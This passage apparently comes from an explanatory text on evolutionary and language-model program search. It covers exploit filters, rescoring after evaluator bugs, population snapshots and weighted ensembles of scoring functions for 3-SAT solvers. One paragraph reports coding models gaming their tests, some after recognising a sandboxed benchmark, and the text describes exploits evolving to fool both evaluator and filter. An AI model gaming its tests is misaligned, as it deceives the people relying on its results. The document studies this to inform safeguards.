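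Missed exploits are harder to deal with, because the search keeps producing new exploits. With the stronger model, Vesper flagged an average of 26 exploits per run without the database and 92 with it. If a filter missed 5% of exploits, each independently, it would have a 26% chance of catching all 26 and less than a 1% chance of catching all 92. The first exploit to get through would take 70% of the parent draws on its island. Its offspring would inherit whatever made it look acceptable, so many would probably pass too, and selection would then favour exploits that fool both the evaluator and the filter.

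If a valid solution appears only once, a false alarm from the exploit filter may remove it for good. A stricter filter misses fewer exploits but increases this risk.

Stronger checks have not eliminated the problem in current models. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found that nearly all the leading coding models it studied tried to game their tests, even in a hardened environment. The attempts recurred across many problems. Some models recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark and continued to exploit it.

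### Starting again after a repair

If the population still contains walkers, fixing the floor bug makes them the best robots again. Even a single walker would then spread through the population as quickly as the first slider did, unless chance removed it early. If no walkers remain, the fix leaves a population of near-identical robots that can no longer slide well.

The engineers also have to rescore the old candidates. MAP-Elites does not re-evaluate its elites, so a slider with a recorded distance of forty metres would keep its cell over any walker that covers ten metres, even though the slider would now cover only one. The same applies to elitist algorithms that store scores.

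Saving copies of the population solves most of this problem. If the engineers save one every five generations, they will have a copy from before the slider appeared and another in which it is still rare. They can score both with the repaired evaluator and continue from the better one. Saving every candidate is safer, and for programs it takes little space. Scoring them all again may take a lot of computing time if each evaluation takes hours.

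Lost lineages may be easier to recover in searches driven by language models than in the genetic searches in earlier sections. In EvoTrace, each run had 100 iterations, but the final program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. Pelleriti and colleagues also chose 36 moments when a search had reached a new best score, and gave a language model the original prompt from each moment ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Engineers who have saved the prompts could therefore rebuild part of a lost lineage without repeating the whole search, though they might not recover the particular idea that made the lost program good.

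Deleted code also tends to return by itself. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. This might restore useful code after a repair, but it could equally bring back an exploit that someone had removed.

A search can make rescoring routine by changing its evaluator as it goes. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, evolved solvers for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a program sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a long list holds. Language models wrote 42 different scoring functions over the course of the search. The system ranked all the stored solvers under each function and combined the rankings, giving each function the weight

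weight = max(median agreement with the other functions, 0) × 0.9^(age in rounds)

before rescaling the weights to add up to one. A function that mostly disagrees with the others gets no weight. One with a median agreement of 0.6 starts at 0.6 and falls to about 0.21 after ten rounds. Because the combined ranking covers every stored solver, an old design can rise again as soon as the criteria change.

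One scoring function predicted performance on large puzzles from results on small ones. It ranked one solver second, although nobody had tested that solver on more than 320 variables. Another solver, which had already handled 1,810 variables, ranked sixth. The combined ranking put the first solver 172nd.

The effect on the final results was mixed. The researchers measured the largest puzzle size at which a solver succeeded more than half the time, starting from 453 variables. In a new run, the combined ranking reached 1,280, which falls between the 2,560 and 640 reached by two runs that used only the original expert-chosen function.

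Agreement among scoring functions is also a poor safeguard if they share a flaw. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra warn that a majority of similar functions will raise one another's weights even when they all measure the wrong thing. They added a supervising agent that can reduce the influence of such functions, but the agent runs on the same language model that wrote the functions.
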